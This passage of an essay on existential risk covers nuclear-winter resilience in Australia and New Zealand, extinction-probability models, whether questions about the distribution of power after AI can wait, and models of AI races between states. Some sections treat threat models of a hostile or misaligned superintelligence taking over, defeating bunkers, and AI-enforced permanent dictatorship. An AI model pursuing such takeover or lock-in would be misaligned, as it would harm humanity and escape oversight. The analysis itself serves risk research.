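A country also needs more than food to function, let alone to be strong. In The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), Nick Wilson said New Zealanders would have enough to eat even if crops fell by 61%, but he worried about "a false security". New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel. Farmers need diesel to harvest food, almost all of which then travels by road. The country also imports valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber and most electronics. In their summary, Boyd and Wilson say that without trade New Zealand could return to something like eighteenth-century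 farming. They disagree with Toby Ord, who wrote that it was hard to see why the country wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions.

Australia looks stronger. It produces about three times as much energy as it uses and spends about nine times as much on defence as New Zealand. But its alliance with the United States and the American-linked intelligence base at Pine Gap could make it a target. It might also face very large numbers of refugees or an invasion.

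*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents about nuclear winters, eruptions, pandemics, power grid failures and similar disasters, and found no place that could withstand all of them. Australia did best overall, and the next best for disasters that block sunlight were Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand. Argentina and Brazil have high inequality and a history of political instability, which slightly weakens OscarD's hope that the southern survivors would be democratic. Jehn and colleagues based their results partly on how often researchers mentioned each country and partly on their own inferences, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking.

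They also found that more democratic and less unequal societies seem to cope better with disasters. For example, more democratic island nations had fewer deaths from Covid-19, and societies with broad political participation did better during a severe cold period in the sixth century. If that holds for larger disasters, how a country divides power beforehand could affect how many of its people survive. The evidence is thin, because the review listed factors that even one document mentioned only once, and Covid was far milder than a nuclear winter.

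### Three chances to avoid extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the road to extinction into three steps. A catastrophe has to start, then it has to become global, and then it has to kill everyone, either at once or by preventing recovery. If c is the probability that it starts, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction, the overall risk is

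p = c × g × e

Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of starting, a 50% chance of then becoming global and a 10% chance of then killing everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. Halving any one of these three probabilities lowers the risk to 0.5%.

Cutting different factors by the same number of percentage points lowers the risk by different amounts. Cutting the chance of starting from 20% to 15% lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, but cutting the chance of killing everyone from 10% to 5% lowers it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given amount of money. They expect the cheapest improvements to run out at each step, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

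Their advice doesn't apply to any factor close to 100%, because it may be very hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so deflecting asteroids and storing food makes more sense.

With a hostile superintelligence, the hardest factor to reduce is probably the last one, the chance that a global attack kills everyone. Suppose the chance that it attacks is 20%, the chance that the attack becomes global is 95%, and the chance that it then kills everyone is also 95%. The risk of extinction is then about 18%, and halving the chance of an attack would reduce it to about 9%. Halving the last factor would have the same effect, but would require raising the chance that anyone survives a global attack from 5% to 52.5%. Bunkers that doubled this chance to 10% would lower the risk of extinction only to about 17%.

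Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also explain why bunkers might fail. An intelligent enemy, unlike a virus, can work out where people would hide and prepare for it. Bunkers that seemed good enough for a nuclear winter could therefore be useless against an AI that had read their designs.

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would make the last factor much smaller, but not necessarily easier to change. That factor depends mostly on whether the AI cares about people, which bunkers can't affect. Developers might be able to affect this through training, but that would be alignment research. The formula also leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive.

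Nuclear war is almost the opposite case. Boyd and Wilson report that most estimates put its probability at around 1% a year, or about 10% over a decade. If such a war had a 50% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and that catastrophe had a 1% chance of ending in extinction, the risk of extinction over the decade would be 0.05%. Food stores and shelters might realistically halve the 1% chance, but that would lower the total risk by only 0.025 percentage points. Lowering the chance of the AI attack in the earlier example from 20% to about 19.97% would reduce the risk by as much.

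Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide money between risks, but with these invented numbers, a person who cared only about extinction would usually choose to prevent the AI catastrophe. They do give one reason to care more about disasters that people survive, which is that such a disaster could leave the world unable to deal with the next one. A government struggling to feed its people might not be able to supervise an AI company.

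### Helping people survive and debating who would lead

Resilience research, which looks for ways to help people survive and rebuild, could help a government make fairly ordinary decisions, such as which seeds to store and where to plant them. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* is about what New Zealand should grow in a nuclear winter. Temperatures there could fall by up to 5°C, and harvests could shrink by 8% to 61%. A fall of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and grain might not ripen at all in the far south.

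*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that cheap foods suited to low sunlight could provide adequate diets even in an extreme nuclear winter, if people had prepared and could increase production quickly. Boyd and Wilson think many countries should develop such foods, while Australia and New Zealand should work on keeping vehicles, power and factories going without imports. Jehn and colleagues warn that bans on food exports could be especially harmful, so governments might also agree in advance to keep trading.

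None of this requires anyone to decide who ought to be strongest afterwards. That debate bears on other decisions, such as whether to sabotage a rival's AI project, whether Australia is safer with or without American bases, and who should control AI if survivors rebuild it. OscarD also suggests putting moral literature in libraries designed to survive a collapse. Some of the interest is more personal. Lili Xia, who models nuclear winter, told Scientific American that when she showed her son a map of the results, he suggested moving to Australia. That might be sensible for one family, but it wouldn't protect everyone else.

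Money spent on resilience might still do more good elsewhere. Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next decade of a nuclear winter that would starve five billion people, and that $100 million of preparation would save 1% of them. The preparation would save 500,000 lives in expectation, at $200 each. If the nuclear winter were ten times less likely and the preparation ten times less effective, each life would cost $20,000. The same $100 million would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 16,000 to save 500,000 lives in expectation.

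That comparison counts only people alive now. Counting future generations usually favours preventing extinction, because survivors of a nuclear war can have descendants. But suppose such a war has a 1% chance of happening, and the survivors would have a 10% chance of never recovering or of recovering into a permanent tyranny. If preparation lowered that 10% to 9%, it would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, as well as saving lives. How resilience work compares with AI safety therefore depends heavily on the chance of a failed recovery. OscarD tried to answer that question, but a list of 74 civilisations is a poor basis for choosing between 1%, 10% and 50%.

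## Whether questions about the aftermath can wait

Someone can agree that the division of power matters a great deal and still think this is the wrong time to study it. If AI kills everyone, early answers will have been useless. If it doesn't, the survivors will know what kind of AI arrived, who built it and what it can do. They may also have superintelligent advisers and no race to win. So perhaps people should concentrate on making sure there are survivors, and leave questions about the division of power to them.

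### The case for waiting

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared people who plan for distant threats to someone nearsighted, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

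He recommended using the early years to choose a direction, build skills, raise money and recruit people. He also allowed for early work on research that has to go through many stages in order. His argument covered existential risk in general, including the risk from AI, so in 2014 it also counted against early alignment research.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued for trusting the survivors in particular. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 October 2022 under the username So8res. He thought people would most likely fail at alignment and destroy themselves. But if they solved it and got through the dangerous period, he felt "pretty good" about their chances of finding a sensible way to decide what came next.

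Soares had several reasons for this. Scientists have often solved problems that looked very hard, and without the threat of destruction they could take as long as they needed. Alignment researchers had already made some progress on how to hand the decision over without imposing their own opinions. Anyone competent and sane enough to solve alignment would probably see that locking in today's morality forever would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs. Most people who locked in their present views would do worse even by their own standards. He advised ending the danger first and making no lasting decisions until then.

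Soares still treats the division of power as important. He expects that a small group may have to take a drastic step to stop everyone else from destroying the world with AI, and he calls this an enormous moral hazard. He wants many more people to discuss what such a group should do with its power. So even under this argument for waiting, some thought about the aftermath is needed now.

His optimism also rests on his view that alignment researchers are egalitarian, humble about their own morals and not nationalistic. He may be right about them, but a researcher who wants to hand the decision over to humanity can do so only if her chief executive or government lets her.

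### Who would be in a position to wait?

The 2024 LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes what could happen if the people in charge are less high-minded. People who run AI projects tend to like power, and it seems easier to build an AI that follows orders than one with good values, so the first aligned AIs will probably obey their owners. If those owners don't stop other groups from building similar systems, every group will have to worry that another will order its AI to hide, improve itself and attack first. Decent people would hesitate to give that order, so the worst people might win.

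One reader saw a contradiction in this, because if the first attack wins, the first group to have such an AI could use the same abilities to stop the race. The author accepted the point but replied that stopping the race might be bloody, and that decent people might put it off until somebody worse acted. The post ends with the hope that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide halt to further development and share the benefits. This hope is fairly close to what Soares wants, and it depends just as much on who reaches superhuman AI first.

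The opportunity to seize power may also come before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. Some people, including the Effective Altruism Forum user Reistad, think that establishing a stable dictatorship would take weaker AI than causing human extinction would. If a small group used such AI to take control of a country and later acquired a superintelligence, nobody else could ask that superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

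This is a good reason to doubt that survivors will start with a clean slate, but it doesn't show that an early dictatorship would last. A government that built a perfect surveillance state in 2028 might still lose to a rival's superintelligence in 2032, or be destroyed along with everyone else by a misaligned one. The argument for working on questions about the aftermath early is much stronger if whoever has control at one stage tends to keep it at the next.

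### How early control could become permanent

MacAskill explains how that might happen in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose the leaders of a world government start with no means of ruling forever, but can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They could spend those years securing the next 20, and those 20 securing the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

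The regime's long-term survival depends heavily on whether each period makes the next one safer. If it had a 10% chance of falling in every period, it would have about a 48% chance of surviving seven periods and a 12% chance of surviving 20, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

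No dictator has held power permanently, because dictators die, their supporters turn on them and their successors want different things. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all these obstacles. Rulers could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of automated police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. From time to time, they could reload the original to check that the working versions' goals hadn't changed. It would be as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton when they disagreed about the US Constitution. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. If rulers could also choose what the next generation wanted, they wouldn't need to spy on it.

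MacAskill mostly uses "lock-in" to mean events that greatly narrow how things can turn out, such as the United States or China becoming permanently dominant, even if the winner's politics later change. Lock-in can happen without a dictator. For example, if defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever holds it first could keep it indefinitely.

Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not be permanent. That is true, but most people would consider a billion years of tyranny long enough to worry about. A better objection is that plans for permanent rule need AI that stays loyal under every kind of pressure, which no company could build in 2026. Storing a perfect copy of an AI would not fix this, because the copy would have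 the same flaws.

MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in how good the future will be, meaning roughly how much is still undecided, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. A third is a lot, but two-thirds would still be undecided in 2100, which gives some support to people who would rather wait.

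### A test for early work

Some questions about the aftermath can wait much more safely than others. One way to tell them apart is to estimate the value of early work on a question by multiplying four things:

value = S × L × C × D

S is the chance that people survive, as in MacAskill's model. L is the chance that the matter becomes fixed before people can reconsider it. C is the chance that early work changes the result, and D is how much better the future would be if it did, as a share of the best feasible future. If L is zero, later people can redo the work with better information, so leaving it to them loses little.

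The table applies this to two questions. All the numbers are invented, and each column might describe a few years of work by a small team.

| | How to divide the galaxies | Who can give orders to the most capable AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival (S) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the matter becomes fixed first (L) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that early work changes the result (C) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
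| Stakes (D) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of early work | 0.0000004 | 0.00002 |

On these numbers, work on who commands AI is 50 times as valuable as work on galaxies. If a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, work on who commands AI does as much good as lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000, and work on galaxies does as much as lowering it by 1 in 250,000.

A pessimist who puts the chance of survival at 5% should divide both values by 16. That makes prevention look better than either kind of work, but it doesn't change which question about the aftermath deserves attention first. The test also doesn't account for how rules about who can give orders to AI might affect survival, for example by making it harder for one reckless executive to order an unsafe launch.

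The value of L for galaxies is debatable. MacAskill points out that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every galaxy within reach, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. Nobody who launches later can catch up with a probe travelling at close to the speed of light. Whoever is strongest when the launches begin could therefore keep nearly everything if the first to arrive becomes the owner, and the richest could do so if there is an auction. If this means that L is 0.5, work on galaxies becomes five times as valuable.

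But people could lower L without deciding who gets which galaxy. They could agree that nobody will send probes beyond the Solar System for now, or without wide approval. They could then put off the difficult question of fair shares until they have better advice. They would still need to decide now how to stop anyone from launching early, but that is a much simpler question.

Agreements about who will control AI are harder to postpone, because they may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both now prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything. If the value of resources rises with their square root, a guaranteed fifth is worth about 45% as much as having everything, while the gamble is worth only 20% as much. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Similarly, almost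 everyone in America might now support rules against a tiny group seizing the government, but people about to gain that kind of power will oppose them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't always leave such problems to later AI systems. Greg Colbourn replied in March 2025 that the paper has little practical value because it assumes that people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown. He is right that this is a large assumption, and doubting it lowers S in the test. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should set S very low unless people stop building superintelligence altogether. But even if they stopped, people could use weaker but still powerful AI systems to take control, and who controls those systems would matter more because there would be more time to misuse them.

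### Are useful answers possible now?

Early work also has to be good enough to use. Forecasts about the aftermath tend to depend on many assumptions, as Mowshowitz shows by listing what the galaxy scenario needs. If a forecast depends on six independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so a detailed tax code written for that future would probably never be used.

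The calculation overstates the problem because assumptions about the future are rarely independent. For example, if humans keep control of governments, they are also more likely to keep their property and to go on collecting taxes. If the first assumption has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the other five has a 95% chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six hold is about 54%. The case for prevention also has several steps. If it had six, each with a 70% chance, multiplying them would give it a 12% chance of being right. Few people who find the case convincing would accept that figure, and they could fairly reply that the steps support each other.

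MacAskill has another answer to people who think that preventing extinction is the only way to predictably improve the very long-term future. A misaligned AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so to say that this would be worse in the long run, you have to compare one kind of civilisation with another. He finds it hard to see why people could make that comparison but could never judge whether the world would be better under American or Chinese dominance. This is a fair point against someone who cares only about the distant future, but someone who opposes an AI takeover because it might kill their children doesn't need to compare civilisations.

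Early work can also avoid detailed forecasts. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate stage, a society well placed to reach an excellent future even if its members don't yet know what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will help.

He thinks such a society would have plenty of wealth and knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. Many different futures would still be possible, and people would make decisions in ways that helped better arguments win. He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have always done badly, and with fixing the most urgent problem each time. Fixing one problem at a time doesn't help anyone decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make better decisions.

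MacAskill's recommendation is close to Soares's. Both want people to make the world safe and keep their options open while they think, and both mention Ord's name for such a period, the "long reflection". They differ mainly over how much preparation it needs. Soares expects the people who solve alignment to arrange it, whereas MacAskill thinks they might not get the chance.

But keeping options open is harder than it sounds. MacAskill wants many futures to remain possible, but he also wants his arrangements to be hard to overturn, which is already rather like lock-in. Overcoming Bias notes that MacAskill has wanted a central power strong enough to hold back change for a while and limit competition between values, and whoever ran that power would be tempted to keep it. A forum user called quinn, replying to Soares, worried that leaving every option open would include the option of torture.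 Ruling that out means deciding at least one thing for everybody in advance.

People also have to guess which options are about to disappear, so they can't avoid forecasting altogether, but much simpler forecasts are enough. For example, you can support a rule that no chief executive may secretly change whom an AI obeys without knowing what money will mean in the year 3000. You only need to think that AI might become powerful and that some chief executive might be tempted to do this.

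### How soon the transition could come

In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Leading researchers in the survey said 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years away, and it is hard to see clearly that far ahead.

Some forecasters now think there is far less time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In a later update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and said it was somewhat more confident in them.

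An automated coder is still well short of a superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about how long the rest would take. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter who follows these forecasts closely first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and found they were closer to Lifland's. The commenter expected the automated coder earlier than Lifland did, but expected AI that outperforms top experts later, and admitted that these views weren't very stable. Once AI fully automates AI research, some people expect three to five years' worth of progress in the following year, while others expect more than ten.

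Forecasters outside this group have allowed for a much longer wait. When MacAskill wrote his essay in August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of artificial general intelligence, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, which left nearly a one-in-four chance that it would not arrive by 2045.

These dates matter because institutions change slowly. In the replies to Soares's post, Rob Bensinger guessed that only one to five years might separate AI that matches top scientists from AI that far surpasses them. He thought most hopes of governing AI needed closer to 50 years. Haydn Belfield called this too pessimistic. Strategists had largely worked out nuclear deterrence by around 1960, and the superpowers signed an arms control agreement based on it in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed one in 1972. The New START nuclear treaty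 took about two years.

If Kokotajlo's median is right, even negotiations as quick as those for New START would have to begin almost immediately to finish before the automated coder arrived. That favours simple rules about who controls AI over founding a new academic field to study galaxies. Someone who expects the transition around 2045 has more reason to take Ord's advice and train people now, so they can answer the questions when the details are clearer.

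### What people are already deciding

Some questions about control can't wait because people are already answering them in their ordinary work. When a company writes a specification for its models, it has to say whose instructions come first if the user, the company and the law conflict. The company also shapes the advice its models give. In an interview with MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin imagined the head of a leading AI company asking its AI whether to launch a product early to keep up with competitors, despite worries that the product was catastrophically misaligned. A model trained to please its user might give a very different answer from one trained to care about everyone the launch could harm.

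MacAskill thinks that an AI's character will matter most if training produces the AI its makers intended, but that it could also make a takeover by a misaligned AI better or worse if some of the intended character survived. This weakens the argument that survivors can rely on better advice. They will have it only if somebody builds AI that gives good advice and the people in charge are willing to share that advice and listen to it.

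Companies and voters are also choosing who will be in office when extremely capable AI arrives. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing one can take months or longer. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, the American president elected in 2024 will still be in office. Boards that want a say over a chief executive who controls such AI would do well to secure that say while the executive still needs them.

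Governments are working on some of the relevant law. They are negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. They are also likely to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last comparable treaty has stayed essentially unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules on government software purchases could determine whether a government has any advanced AI of its own to consult in a crisis.

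Acting early is also risky. Sceptics of AI regulation argue that bad rules adopted too soon could lock society into a fragile order that suits nobody. One way to avoid this, according to MacAskill, is to make commitments explicitly temporary, and *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that might force civilisation onto a single path. For example, countries could ban interstellar probes for ten years and then reconsider. A temporary rule about who commands AI is harder to make, because whoever is in command when the rule expires will have the most influence over what replaces it.

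## Whether asking who comes out ahead speeds the race

Early work on questions of power could do harm as well as use up time. A government that keeps hearing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world may decide it must be first, and may skip safety work to get there. If debates about relative strength encourage this, they make it less likely that anyone survives.

### How rivalry reduces safety

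In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this danger. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

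A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the team that lost. So the second team stays behind as long as

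s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. The table shows the outcomes for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff if it overtakes | Second team's payoff if it stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
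| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader takes as much safety as it can before overtaking becomes worthwhile.

Enmity (e) here measures how bad a rival's success would be relative to a disaster, so it can fall without anyone liking the rival better. Suppose two governments each value their own success at 100, the other's at 60, and an AI disaster, which they expect to be bad but limited, at 50. Losing the race would be 40 points worse than winning and a disaster would be 50 points worse, so e is 40/50, or 0.8, and a leader ahead by 0.2 would choose a safety level of only 0.25. If both governments came to believe that a disaster would kill everyone, they might value it at −100. Enmity would then fall to 40/200, or 0.2, and the same leader could choose complete safety.

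They could reach the same point by agreeing to share the benefits. If they still valued a disaster at 50 but each now valued the other's success at 90, enmity would be 10/50, again 0.2. So in this model, warning people that everyone could die and making credible plans to share power both slow the race by lowering enmity. Whether a debate about the aftermath speeds up the race depends on what it leads people to expect. For example, an essay would raise enmity if it convinced a government that the loser will get nothing, while a treaty guaranteeing the loser a decent share would lower it.

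The model is also a reason to be careful about discussing who is ahead. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 80% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and about 87% if everybody knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 92% and about 93%. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. This counts against publishing detailed comparisons of AI projects, but it has little bearing on research into how survivors should share power.

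Armstrong and colleagues left a lot out to keep the model simple. All teams are equally hostile to one another, only the winner's precautions matter, and nobody can start a war or sign a treaty. The model also excludes enmity above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. It shows why enmity would be dangerous in a race like this, but we can't learn from it how much enmity there is between real governments or whether essays about galaxies add to it.

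### What countries fear about losing

The forum paper *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes losing look almost as bad as possible. It predicts that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest. Its lead will then grow until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can overpower everyone else. Without international coordination, the superpowers are likely to race, and the race would end in one of three ways:

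- One country wins and gains a decisive advantage over all the others.
- People lose control of AI, which kills them or permanently takes away their power.
- A country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, and a major war follows.

The war could happen because the trailing country sees that its position will only get worse. Smaller countries couldn't compete and would have little power to make the superpowers stop. They might ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For that to work, the superpower has to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. If the chance of winning were 50%, and the other two conditions each had a 70% chance of holding, the wager would succeed about a quarter of the time. Even then, nothing would stop the superpower from ignoring its ally's sovereignty.

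This forecast depends on access to AI mattering more than everything else. According to the paper, the future is much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate its own research. A related forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, lists a stable world with several powers as one possible outcome. Treating "the winner takes everything" as an established fact would be a mistake, especially since a government that believed it would have more reason to attack first.

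Role-playing games offer some evidence about how people might behave. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019 to simulate the future of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the people who run the game, reports that strong safety efforts frequently failed near the end because states that were behind started a conflict to keep a rival from permanently imposing its dominance and values on the world. Players may be readier than governments to start a war, since nobody will die in a game. But the games suggest that a plan to prevent catastrophe can fail if it ignores who will be in charge afterwards.

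One hopeful answer is that if an unaligned superintelligence would kill Americans and Chinese people alike, they have as much reason to cooperate against it as against an approaching asteroid. They could agree to stop building it and settle their other disagreements slowly, as countries have long had to do.

This argument supports stopping AI better than it supports letting somebody build it on everyone's behalf, because one government's utopia could be horrible for everyone else. It also depends on officials believing that AI would be uncontrollable. If they think they might be able to control it, a vivid account of what superintelligence could do may sound to them like a weapon they had better get first. So warning about extinction can accidentally speed up the race, just as talking about winners can.

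### Is a rival's victory bad enough to justify racing?

The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should race hard to stay ahead of China, because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought that racing could help with safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and the leader could use some of that time to work on alignment. He thought America could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

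The model partly supports him. If enmity stays at 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety. But racing can also frighten the rival. If that raises enmity from 0.4 to 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even though the lead has doubled.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call Aschenbrenner's fear of totalitarianism reasonable but doubt his plan, because China might start a war before America finished and an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. They also doubt that an American government that won the race would spend its lead on safety. They write that the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

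Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", meaning that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought the same way about AI might accept a chance of more than 10% that humanity loses control. Someone who considers Chinese rule as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1 and won't slow down out of fear of death alone. But they would need to believe that Chinese rule would be about that bad for everyone, permanently, which is much harder to defend than the claim that it would be bad.

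Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two self-interested states that can either race or pause. They assume that a state that races to superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified version shows how their argument works. Say that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, assume that the racer has a 90% chance of getting there first. Racing is then worth

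0.9 × 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.15 × C

That is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2. So a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as winning would be good. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 because the winner shared some of the benefits, C would only need to be above about 1.1.

Pausing is much less attractive if the rival races anyway, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%. On these numbers, if the loser gets nothing, a state should pause alone only if C is above about 22. If C is between 2 and 22, both states would be willing to pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Each state therefore needs a way to check that the other has stopped, as well as a fear of shared death.

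Roussel and colleagues also found that pausing makes sense in more situations when states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. They think governments are becoming more likely to see the danger, partly because public concern is rising. For example, 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The poll is only indirect evidence of what governments believe, and the institute had called for a ban.

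### Making promises that rivals can believe

A plan for sharing power reduces the motive to race only if the likely losers believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. And the people who made the promise might leave office, or change their minds once they had the power to break it.

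Patell and Guest think it would be hard to make such a promise believable if everyone were certain that America alone was about to gain overwhelming power. In practice, other governments won't be certain that AI can give a country that much power, that America will get it first, or that America would want to crush them, so a fairly modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from starting a war. America could, for example, make public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that AI models follow.

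Debating which country or investor will end up with the most can make each side more afraid of losing, but research on guarantees for the losers could make that fear less justified.

### The private scramble for a place

Individuals can get caught up in a race too. Someone who fears joining a "permanent underclass" may take a job at an AI company for the shares, or buy shares in one. A talented engineer helps the company move faster. Buying shares from another investor doesn't give the company money directly, but enough buyers can push up the price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money. *Contra AI 2040* also warned that such people have a reason to oppose safety measures that might delay their payout.

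Telling people that AI may kill everyone doesn't remove the temptation to join an AI company, because each person has so little effect on the risk. Imagine that humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and that a job at an AI company would make surviving 5% better for the person who takes it. Each extra hire lowers the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points. If surviving without the job is worth 1, taking it raises that person's expected value from 0.8 to about 0.84. But if 10,000 people take jobs for this reason, the chance of survival falls to 70%, and the expected value for each of them falls to 0.7 × 1.05, or about 0.74, which is less than the 0.8 they started with.

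Such a job would also be hard to justify morally. On these invented numbers, each new employee causes about 80,000 deaths in expectation, mostly among people who will never own the shares. The calculation would be different for someone who joined an alignment team and lowered the risk.

The other common reply is that the scramble is useless. If AI kills everyone, the shares will be worthless. If AI goes well, Alexander expects people with modest savings to be comfortable, and *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that an AI that cared about humanity would respect today's shareholdings. This reply could change people's behaviour more than another warning about extinction, because it disputes the value of the 5% gain that makes the job tempting. A believable promise that everyone will have enough would have a similar effect, but it would have to convince people without savings as well as those with them.

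There is a little experimental evidence about how people act in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

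The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, with odds nearly twice as high in some versions of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

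This fits the idea that competition can outweigh a warning about danger, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Also, careless players could set back only themselves, whereas a careless AI developer might kill everyone.

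### Racing and slowing since July 2026

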